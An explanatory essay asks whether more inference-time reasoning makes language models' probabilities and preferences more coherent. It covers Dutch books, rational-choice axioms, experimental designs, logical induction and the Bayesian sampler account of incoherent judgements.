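# Does extra inference-time computation make a language model's beliefs and preferences more coherent?

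## What coherence means, and how a model is given more computation

Coherence is agreement among a reasoner's own judgements. Large language models often make judgements that conflict with each other. Suppose a model chooses gamble A, an 80% chance of $10, over gamble B, a 20% chance of $40. In a separate session, someone asks the same model for the lowest price at which it would sell each gamble, and it gives a higher price for B. Each answer is reasonable alone, but they conflict because the model ranks A above B when choosing and B above A when pricing.

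People show this pattern too. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the finding to experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. It gives a simple standard for agreement between choices and valuations: anyone who prefers a sure $14 to a 50% chance of $30 should value that gamble at less than $14. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, reports the same pattern in four commercial language models.

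Inference-time computation is the work a trained model does while answering, with its weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. Developers now let users decide how much of this computation a model uses. It usually takes the form of reasoning text written before the reply. Such reasoning helps with many mathematical and coding problems, but researchers have reached different conclusions about whether it also makes a model's probabilities, choices and stated values more consistent with one another.

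Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models against the standard axioms of rational choice and found that models that think before answering satisfy them more often. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for probabilities that ought to agree and found that the amount of reasoning did not predict how well the probabilities agreed. Both results can be right, because *Sparks of Rationality* compares thinking with not thinking when models make choices, while *Latent Coherence* compares longer with shorter reasoning when models give probabilities. Much of the dispute comes from treating these as the same question.

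The question also matters for AI safety, beyond the reliability of chatbots. According to an old argument, incoherent agents waste resources, so capable agents will end up acting as though they pursued a consistent goal. If thinking longer made models coherent in general, that would give the argument some support.

### Coherent beliefs

A set of beliefs is coherent when it obeys the rules of probability. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, an event that is certain has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. So the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1.

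Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. By these numbers, $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1.00 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1.00 if it stays dry. If the forecaster buys both for $1.20, exactly one ticket pays, so the forecaster loses $0.20 whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by someone's own probabilities but together guarantee that person a loss. A forecaster who gives 0.4 to each event would also lose $0.20, by selling both tickets for $0.80 and then owing $1.00.

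*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), an economist's proposal for testing AI systems, builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if some proper probability distribution contains them all. The theorem also gives a measure of how badly a set of probabilities breaks the rules, which is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee for each dollar staked in total. This measure is zero for coherent probabilities. In the rain example, two $1.00 stakes guarantee a profit of $0.20, so the measure is 0.10.

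A researcher can test a model's coherence without placing any bets. One check is to ask the model for the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't, add the two and subtract 1. The result should be zero. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe this check in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, along with one for two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which should also equal zero. They report that the results for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, differed systematically from zero, in a pattern much like that of human answers.

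### Coherent preferences

The usual standard for coherent choices is the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Tak and colleagues turn each axiom into prompts for a language model, which makes the axioms easier to grasp.

Completeness requires that an agent can compare any two options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that the agent may be indifferent between them. Tak and colleagues offer a model $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then offer the same pair in reverse order. They count it as a violation if the model calls the options incomparable or if its answer depends on the order.

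Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. One test has the model compare, two at a time, a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death. The model fails only if its choices form a cycle, such as preferring the lie to the truth, the truth to the silence, and the silence to the lie.

Independence means that whatever two gambles share should not affect which one an agent prefers. If an agent prefers a trip to Paris over a trip to Rome, it should also prefer a coin toss for Paris over a coin toss for Rome, where tails means staying at home in both cases.

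Continuity, the most technical of the four, rules out any outcome so good or so bad that no probability could offset it. In the test, the model chooses between a certain $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10, as the chance of the $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent agent switches from the $20 to the gamble once.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it assigned a value to each outcome and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Such an agent is called an expected utility maximizer. The axioms don't specify which outcomes the agent should value, so an agent that values paperclips above everything else can satisfy them.

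Some of Tak and colleagues' tests tell us more about a model's preferences than others. Their independence and continuity tests need options with a known order, so they instruct the model to maximize its monetary gain. The model then has to do a simple calculation, and a failure looks more like bad arithmetic than incoherent preferences. Their completeness and transitivity tests often leave the goal open, so they come closer to measuring what most people would mean by a model's own preferences.

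The counterpart of the Dutch book is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A and pays $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. The model in the opening example can be exploited in a similar way. If it prices A at $7 and B at $9, and will both buy and sell at those prices, it will trade B for A, sell A for $7, and buy B back for $9.

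An agent can escape by refusing to trade or by anticipating the scheme, so the pump does not prove that every circular preference will cost money. It is useful here because it exposes a conflict among preferences that each look harmless. Such exploits do work on language models, though. Andrews cites a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper that constructed both Dutch books and money pumps against them.

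Stated values need a looser standard, because a model asked what it thinks of euthanasia or free trade often gives neither a probability nor a choice between gambles. Here consistency means that the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, when the options are reordered, and when the question is asked again in a fresh session. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) measures order consistency as 1 minus the average gap between how often a model picks an option when it is listed first and when it is listed second. If those rates are 90% and 30%, the gap is 0.6. The paper treats changes in the requested explanation the same way, and scores the contrast between gains and losses with a similar formula.

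Which changes to a prompt should leave a model's answer the same is partly a judgement call. Andrews counts it as a real violation when a model answers a paraphrased question differently, but recommends keeping the model's assigned role fixed throughout a test, because it is unclear why a model playing an economist should agree with the same model playing a poet. This seems right, and it means that a consistency score depends on which variations the experimenter considers irrelevant.

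### Accuracy and noise

Coherence is different from accuracy. A forecaster who every day gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.9, and no rain 0.1, is coherent but nearly always wrong. As Andrews notes, a model can also be well calibrated on many events, so that events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and still give probabilities that contradict each other.

When two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, so incoherence is evidence of error even where nobody knows the truth, though coherent answers can also be wrong. If a model can compute the correct answers to a set of related questions, getting them all right also makes its answers coherent. Greater coherence on arithmetic-like tasks may therefore be weak evidence of greater coherence on tasks with no answer to compute.

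Incoherence is also easily confused with noise. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually choosing each with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Ku and colleagues report that repeated probability judgements vary most when their average is in the middle of the scale, for GPT-4 as for people. Suppose that a model's answers for rain range from 0.5 to 0.7 and average 0.6, while its answers for no rain average 0.4. Many individual pairs of answers won't add up to 1, but the averages do, so the mismatch is sampling noise. If both sets average 0.6, the incoherence is persistent, and repeating the questions won't remove it. Potash separates the two by asking questions in three wordings and removing the part of the disagreement that changes with the wording.

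The coherence of a model's choices can be judged by which option it picks more often. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on moral dilemmas, giving each twelve sets of choices that varied in severity and order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choice frequencies fitted a single ranking of moral principles. In only 8 did the model also apply its ranking decisively, with choice probabilities of at least nine in ten. No model's choices fitted a single ranking in all twelve sets. Counting every wavering answer as a contradiction would have made these models look much less coherent, while considering only each model's best set would have missed the sets that fitted no single ranking.

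### Ways to spend more computation

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all the answers a model could write as a tree. Each partial answer is a branching point, each possible next token starts a branch, and each finished answer is a leaf. Extra computation can go into one path, into reaching many leaves, or into choosing which unfinished branches to continue.

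With longer reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps in a single attempt and conditions its later text on them. This helps with problems that can be solved in stages, but an early mistake stays in the context and can cause errors in every later step. Because the model has no other attempt to use instead, it can recover only by correcting the mistake.

In self-revision, the model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft and writes a new one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) groups the best-known method, Self-Refine, with long reasoning and lists two weaknesses for both: early errors propagate, and too much depth leads to overthinking.

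In parallel sampling, the model answers the same question several times independently, and a rule then picks or combines the answers. A vote takes the most common answer. Alternatively, a scoring program, often another language model, can select the answer it rates highest. Hariri and colleagues warn that a larger pool gives an imperfect scorer more chances to overrate a bad answer.

In search, a program scores partial lines of reasoning, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. This saves computation when the scores are accurate, but poor scores may cause the program to discard every path to the right answer, and later computation cannot recover it.

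These methods should affect coherence differently. Voting or averaging over samples reduces noise but doesn't remove a persistent conflict. If a model tends to give rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6, the averages will still add up to about 1.2. Longer reasoning could in principle remove the conflict, if the model works out both answers from the same considerations. But in most experiments, researchers ask the related questions in separate sessions, and none of these methods ordinarily compares answers across sessions, so any agreement depends on the model reaching compatible answers independently.

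### Four ways to compare less thinking with more

The cleanest comparison available to most researchers uses one set of weights with reasoning switched off and then on. Tak and colleagues do this with Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has both modes. Since the weights are identical, any difference must come from the switch. But the switch may change which trained habits the model uses as well as how much text it produces, and the LessWrong post on gambles describes commercial reasoning settings as "bundles, not clean mechanisms". An on-off experiment can therefore show that turning reasoning on makes answers more coherent, but not that the amount of computation is the cause.

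Using several effort levels allows a finer test, because a real effect of computation should grow, or at least change in an orderly way, as effort rises. But a higher effort setting doesn't guarantee that the model reasons more. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on a set of forced choices. The model reasoned in none of 720 answers at low effort and in 24 of 720 at high effort. Its choices barely changed, as one would expect with so little added reasoning. Effort labels also mean different things at different companies. In Potash's experiment, Grok 4.7 set to low produced about 7,200 reasoning tokens per answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol set to medium produced about 400. A study of effort levels therefore needs to report how many reasoning tokens the model produced.

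Researchers who can run a model themselves can control the length of its reasoning more directly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, which cuts the reasoning off at a maximum length, or lengthens it by suppressing the marker that ends the thinking stage and adding the word "Wait". The forced text may differ from what the model would have written unprompted, so if longer reasoning has no effect on coherence, the poor quality of the added text could be the reason.

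A third design compares a reasoning model with a model trained for ordinary dialogue, usually from the same family. Ge and colleagues compared choices between gambles across 20 models and found two clear clusters. Reasoning models mostly chose the higher expected payoff and were little affected by the order of the options or by whether the problem was framed as gains or losses. Conversational models were sensitive to both. However, the two kinds of model have different weights and were trained on different material. Hariri and colleagues note that such models can differ in training signal, style of reasoning and amount of computation all at once, so this comparison alone cannot show which of these caused a difference in behavior.

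Ge and colleagues point to training for mathematical reasoning as the key factor. In a side experiment, they asked models for no explanation, a single sentence, or a mathematical justification. The single sentence brought most models closer to maximizing expected payoff, while the longer justification often did worse than the single sentence, especially among conversational models. This fits their explanation, because the longer justification should have done better if more text were enough. Tak and colleagues also use a sibling pair, from the open Olmo 3 family, but their Qwen3 comparison is stronger evidence about the role of deliberation. The Olmo 3 pair does not isolate that role, although they present it as a way to do so.

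In the last design, researchers change no settings. They use the natural variation in reasoning length between questions and between runs to check whether longer reasoning goes with more coherent answers. Such data are easy to collect but can easily mislead, because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and worse answers. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) shows how large this distortion can be, though for accuracy rather than coherence. In one small Qwen3 model, reasoning length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. When Wang and Reid paired short and long attempts at the same question that followed the same plan, the difference in accuracy almost disappeared. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer attempts were half a percentage point less accurate on a set of mathematics problems.

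Potash compares three wordings of one item, which removes differences in question difficulty, but some attempts at the same question still go worse than others. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that even among attempts at a single question, shorter ones tend to be more accurate, and traced this to the share of failed steps. An attempt that follows a wrong path becomes longer as a result. Natural variation can therefore show whether length is a useful sign of coherence in a given model, but finding out how longer thinking would affect that model requires making it think for longer.

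## Logical induction: a limited reasoner that becomes coherent in the limit

It is easy to check whether the probabilities of rain and no rain are coherent, because they must add up to 1. Keeping a large body of beliefs coherent is much harder, because the rules of probability also cover logical consequences. If A implies B, a coherent reasoner must give B at least as high a probability as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how demanding this is with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation. A fully coherent reasoner therefore knows every digit of π and everything else that follows from what it already accepts, which philosophers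 call logical omniscience.

Anyone who falls short of this standard is open to a Dutch book. For example, a bookmaker who has computed a digit of π can bet on it against someone who hasn't, and is certain to win. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) discusses a related complaint by the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking proposed relaxing the rule so that an implication constrains a person's probabilities only once they have proved it. This is more realistic, but it gives no guidance on what to believe before finding a proof.

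Even a finite list of probabilities can be hard to check for coherence. Suppose someone gives probabilities to statements about n yes-or-no events, such as "it rains or the train is late". The list is coherent if a total probability of 1 can be spread over the 2ⁿ possible combinations of events so that every statement gets its stated probability. With 50 events, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether such a distribution exists probabilistic satisfiability, and *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes that, by de Finetti's theorem, it is the same problem as checking for coherence.

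The problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short argument for this. Whenever a solution exists, there is also one that uses few of the combinations, which makes it quick to check. If every stated probability is 1, the task becomes the standard hard problem of deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. According to *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*, probabilistic satisfiability stays hard even if each statement joins at most two events or their negations with "or", although the non-probabilistic problem is easy in that case.

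These results describe the worst case. An event and its negation have only two possible combinations of truth values, so computational hardness doesn't explain GPT-4's failure to give them probabilities that add up to 1. Hardness matters more for a reasoner with thousands of connected beliefs, which can't expect to find every conflict among them however long it thinks.

### A market in mathematical claims

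Garrabrant and his co-authors wanted a standard that a limited reasoner could meet, so they weakened the Dutch book test. Under their version, a reasoner's beliefs may be exploitable in principle, as long as no efficient strategy can exploit them without limit.

"Logical Induction" represents the reasoner's beliefs as market prices. Each day the reasoner posts prices between $0 and $1 for sentences in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 represents a probability of 75%. A theorem prover runs alongside the market and slowly adds to a public list of proved sentences.

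The traders are computer programs that each day receive the whole history of prices, including that day's, and produce orders to buy or sell. A trader's running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change never causes a sudden jump in what it buys or sells.

A trader's cash and shares have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits what the prover has published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor. The criterion allows a trader to make a large profit, as long as the profit is finite.

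Suppose the market prices a sentence and its negation at $0.60 each. As with the rain tickets, a trader that sells one share of each is certain to gain $0.20. The trader can do this without determining which sentence is true or what either one means. If the market posts the same prices every day, the trader makes $20 in 100 days without risking a loss. Its profits grow without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

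A trader that always sold a whole share when the prices added up to more than 1 would break the continuity rule. A permitted version trades in proportion to the error e, which is the sum of the two prices minus 1. It sells e shares of each sentence, or buys them if e is negative, and gains e × e = e² that day. At $0.60 and $0.60, it sells a fifth of a share of each and gains $0.04. Its total profit is the sum of e² over all days, which would grow without limit if the error kept returning to 0.1, or to any other fixed size. Since the criterion rules out unlimited profit, the error must shrink towards zero, so the sum of the two prices must approach 1.

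### How the algorithm sets each day's prices

Before posting prices, the algorithm computes what the traders would do at each possible set of prices. It then chooses prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

The algorithm starts from a list that contains every efficient trader, and on day n it uses the first n of them. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget allows. It then forms one combined trader by adding up all the orders, with weights that halve at each step down the list. Finally, it searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

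Such prices always exist because the orders are continuous. If a sentence's price is raised whenever the combined trader would buy it and lowered whenever the trader would sell it, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices will stay unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make money. Without continuity, there might be no such prices. For example, if a trader bought the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise, no price for that sentence would be stable.

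The combined trader gains less than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + … = $1 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would exploit it too, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader and the other traders in it can lose only a bounded amount. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The toy case shows how well this can work and how slow it can be. If the trader that checks a sentence against its negation were the only trader, the algorithm could still price both at $0.60 on day 4, because the trader would gain $0.04 and the limit on gains is $0.0625. It could not do so on day 5, when the limit is $0.03125. By day 20 the error could be at most about 0.001.

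In the full market, however, the same trader has very little weight. If it were 100th on the list, its weight would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the bounds in the proof would let it earn up to about 3 × 2¹⁰⁰ dollars, which allows an error of 0.2 on roughly 10³² days. Other traders may well correct the error much sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### What the theorems do and do not guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges, since a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. They also prove that the limiting prices are fully coherent. The price of every provable sentence converges to 1 and that of every refutable sentence to 0, while sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute get probabilities that obey the rules of probability theory.

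Agreement in the limit isn't very impressive alone, because a much simpler program could eventually get every provable sentence right by giving each one a probability of 0 until a proof appeared and then switching to 1. The more interesting theorems concern what a logical inductor learns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes so long on large inputs that nobody can run it. Once n is large enough, the logical inductor gives a probability close to 1 by day n to the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Its probabilities for the three separate outputs also add up to about 1, even though it can't yet tell which output is correct. More generally, a logical inductor learns any linear relationship between the truth values of sentences, provided that an efficient program can list the cases. This result is the closest to what people hope for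 from a thoughtful language model, which is coherent probabilities on questions the model can't answer.

Over time, a logical inductor's probability for a sentence also approaches the probability it expects to assign after more thought. If it could foresee that further thinking would raise the probability, it would raise it now. By the same standard, a language model would be less coherent if its quick answers differed from its considered ones in a predictable direction.

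A logical inductor's prices are not guaranteed to be coherent on any given day. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23 and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because one bad day gives traders only a finite profit. There is also no theorem that prices are more coherent on day 200 than on day 100.

There is also no general way to calculate how long the process takes. Suppose a program could give, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking its price against those days. If the sentence is provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, so for some small enough margin we would eventually see the price outside the margin after the given day. But no program can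 decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can give these days for every provable sentence and margin.

The authors also describe the algorithm's "abysmal runtime" and say it is not meant for practical use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that the theory lacks any effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs. This is a serious gap for the question of inference-time computation, because logical induction shows that a limited reasoner can approach coherence but does not show whether ten times as many reasoning tokens should make a noticeable difference.

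### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but makes no decisions. If an agent used those probabilities to pick the option with the highest expected value, its estimates for the options it didn't take would be hard to correct, because it would never see the rewards they would have brought. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it receives.

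Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational if it meets two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it repeatedly and found that the total shortfall between promised and received rewards keeps growing.

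In their main example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment x, which varies from round to round, and a bet that pays the value (0 or 1) of a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must rise to at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 1/2 on average, so this hypothesis also proves reliable and the agent's estimates must rise to at least 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and 1/2 on average. It can do that only by betting when x is below 1/2 and taking the sure payment when x is above 1/2, apart from a vanishing share of rounds. The agent learns to treat the digit as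 a fair coin without computing it, which resolves Savage's complaint about wasteful calculation.

An agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its account balance. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the bid from its account, and adds the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the digit bet loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, and soon can't bid enough to win. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so early bad luck can't exclude a good hypothesis forever.

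Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option always guarantees a minimum amount, and the agent can easily identify that option, the agent will earn at least that amount on average in the long run. So an agent that can always refuse a trade and keep its money can't lose to a money pump forever, although it may lose many times first. They leave open whether some version of their requirements would also imply the coherence properties of logical induction. The theory guarantees good long-run earnings, but it doesn't show that all the agent's choices fit a single consistent set of preferences.

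The theory also links rationality to computation more directly than logical induction does. If the hypotheses include everything computable within a given time limit, the agent can't run within that limit, except in trivial cases. To avoid falling for a class of patterns, it has to use more computation than the patterns require.

### When being closer to coherence is better

A limited reasoner will still be incoherent on any given day. The philosophers Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona have done much of the work on whether it should care about being less incoherent. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, summarizes the central result of Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, which is that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some way of moving it towards coherence is guaranteed to make it more accurate and less open to Dutch books.

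The words "some way" matter here. For example, a forecaster might give rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.3. The error is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't). The table compares three ways to make the probabilities add up to 1.

| Rain, no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.30 (original) | 0.10 | 1.30 |
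| 0.80, 0.20 (subtract 0.1 from each) | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.75, 0.25 (divide each by 1.2) | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.70, 0.30 (lower only the first) | 0.18 | 0.98 |

All three repairs remove the Dutch book, but only subtracting the same amount from each probability reduces the error whatever the weather turns out to be. Dividing by the total is a natural repair, but it makes this forecaster less accurate if it rains. Rescaling a model's answers so that they add up to 1 therefore makes them coherent, but not necessarily more accurate.

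A partial repair can also create a new conflict. Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 0.6 to rain, 0.6 to no rain and 0.5 to heavy rain. Lowering rain to 0.4 makes the first two sum to 1, but now heavy rain is more likely than rain. Lowering no rain to 0.4 instead would have fixed the sum without creating a new conflict. A model that passes one coherence check more often after thinking longer may have become less coherent in other ways, so experiments need several kinds of check.

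Konek accepts Staffel's strategy but disputes part of the measurement. A set of probabilities that is open to a Dutch book is certainly flawed, but the size of the possible loss is a poor measure of how well the probabilities would guide action. Konek instead recommends strictly proper scoring rules, such as the squared error in the table, which reward forecasters for reporting exactly what they believe. If the scores for accuracy and for practical value are similar enough, some move towards coherence is again guaranteed to improve both.

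Babic's more basic objection is that judgements about which of two incoherent agents is more rational depend too much on luck. This seems to me to apply more to comparisons between different models than to comparisons of a single model before and after a particular repair, where the guarantee holds whatever happens.

Incoherent reasoners also need a way to learn from evidence, but the standard rule, conditionalization, is undefined for incoherent starting probabilities. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, extend one of the main arguments for conditionalization to get a standard for judging plans for updating that applies whether or not the agent starts out coherent. So a reasoner doesn't have to repair all its beliefs before it can learn sensibly.

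### What a language model has and lacks

A logical inductor keeps a permanent record of its prices, and its traders can act on any conflict they find there. A language model has a similar record within a single session. If it writes that rain has a probability of 0.6, that text is still in its context when it estimates the probability of no rain. It has no such record across separate sessions, but it can still consider the related question itself. For example, when asked for the probability of no rain, it can estimate the probability of rain and subtract it from 1.

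The market also loses money on every lasting conflict between its prices. A language model faces no such penalty while it reasons, so a contradiction can survive any amount of thinking if the model never checks for it. Researchers can add a penalty by trading against the model's forecasts. They don't always need to know the truth, since the trader in the toy case profited without knowing which sentence was true. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues requires more, because it learns from the reward that follows each choice, and a model receives no reward for giving its opinion on euthanasia.

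The largest difference is that a logical inductor revises its prices over many days, while a model on a higher effort setting writes a longer text with the same weights. By day 200, the inductor has posted 200 sets of prices and adjusted them to a growing number of traders. The theorems describe this long run, so they are compatible with an experiment in which longer reasoning fails to improve coherence. A correction that a model makes while reasoning lasts only as long as the text stays in its context, and the next session starts with the same tendency to err. Training is more like the inductor's long run because its corrections last, although it usually rewards good answers rather than answers that are consistent with each other.

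## Judging from samples: why more thought could help, and when it stops helping

Logical induction describes where a reasoner ends up after unlimited thought, but not how much another hour of thinking will help. A theory from psychology makes predictions about how much more thinking helps reasoners who estimate probabilities by calling cases to mind. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) proposed the theory in *The Bayesian Sampler* to explain why people's probability judgements conflict in systematic ways.

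### Estimating from a few cases

The running example is a fairground game in which players throw a ball to knock a coconut off a stick. To judge the chance of success, a person remembers or imagines some throws and counts the hits. The share of hits is too extreme an estimate when the sample is small, since one hit in one throw would give 100%. The Bayesian sampler adds b extra hits and b extra misses to the count. With b = 1, one hit in one throw gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds.

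Suppose the person draws N cases, each of which has probability p of being a success. The average estimate is then

p × N/(N + 2b) + b/(N + 2b).

This value always lies between p and one half. It moves closer to one half as b grows and closer to p as N grows. With s = b/(N + 2b), the formula becomes (1 − 2s)p + s.

The pull improves accuracy on average if b roughly suits the events the person meets, but it makes the estimates break some rules of probability. "A or B" happens when A happens, or when B happens without A, so P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) should equal zero. In the average estimates, the parts that depend on p cancel, leaving s + s − s = s. With b = 1, s is 0.167 for 4 samples and 0.01 for 98.

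The check P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) still comes out at zero, because two terms add s and two subtract it. A statement and its negation also still add up to 1 on average, because the pull raises one by as much as it lowers the other. An experimenter who asked only about statements and their negations would miss the shrinkage.

The theory can also explain the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than B alone. Zhu and his co-authors suggest that people draw fewer samples for a conjunction because each one takes longer to check. Suppose B has a probability of 0.10 and "A and B" has 0.08. With b = 1, 18 samples for B and 8 for the conjunction, the average estimates are 0.14 for B and 0.164 for the conjunction, which is the wrong order. With ten times as many samples for each, the estimates are 0.104 and 0.090, which is the right order.

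The table shows what the theory predicts as N grows, again with b = 1. The spread is the standard deviation of repeated estimates.

| Samples (N) | Average estimate when p = 0.10 | Spread | Average of P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| 18 | 0.14 | 0.064 | 0.05 |
| 98 | 0.108 | 0.030 | 0.01 |
| 998 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

More independent samples should therefore reduce both noise and persistent incoherence, with diminishing returns. The first 18 samples remove nine tenths of the incoherence, while the last 900 reduce it by less than 0.01. The top row shows that consistency scores can mislead, because a reasoner that always answers 0.5 has no noise but is as incoherent as this theory allows.

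The stage at which samples are combined also matters. Averaging 25 separate answers, each based on 4 samples, reduces the noise but leaves the average estimate at 0.23 and the check at 0.167, because each answer has already been shrunk towards one half. Pooling all 100 samples and shrinking once would bring the check down to about 0.01. Averaging a model's final answers is like averaging the 25 separate answers.

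Costello and Watts's *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) gives a rival explanation, in which people misread each remembered case with probability d, counting a hit as a miss or the reverse. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d)p + d, the same formula with d in place of s. Drawing more cases doesn't lower d, because d is an error rate per case. If this explanation is right, more thought makes answers vary less but leaves them just as incoherent on average.

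The two theories differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given ice. Zhu and his co-authors asked 59 people about pairs of closely related weather conditions. The Bayesian sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 people, and the noise account best fitted those of 18. The result was less clear for the spread of individual answers, where the noise account did as well or better once the fits allowed large samples. So even for people, it is unclear whether more sampling would remove the incoherence.

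### The same patterns in language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They asked the models for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and combined the answers into checks like those above. As in people, the more the added terms in a check outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the result was from zero. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

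This is weak evidence that the models were sampling. Zhu and Griffiths link next-word prediction to the Bayesian sampler by mathematical analogy, and they acknowledge that the noise account also fits their data. A model that often answered 0.5 for no particular reason would produce the same pattern. They also told the models to reply with only a number, so the results describe models answering without written reasoning.

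In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation summed to almost exactly 1, though it still committed some conjunction fallacies. The Bayesian sampler predicts that these probabilities will sum to 1 however few samples are drawn, so the first result doesn't show that the shrinkage has gone.

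Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a test that can detect it. They studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items where exactly one of three labels applied. When they asked about each label separately, the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The sampler's formula predicts a total of 1 + s, so s is about 0.14, the value for roughly five samples with b = 1. With that s, the formula also predicts an average of 0.62 for questions of the form "is it X or Y?", which matches Jev's average. It predicts the same 0.62 for "is it not Z?", which describes the same event, but Jev averaged 0.67 on those questions.

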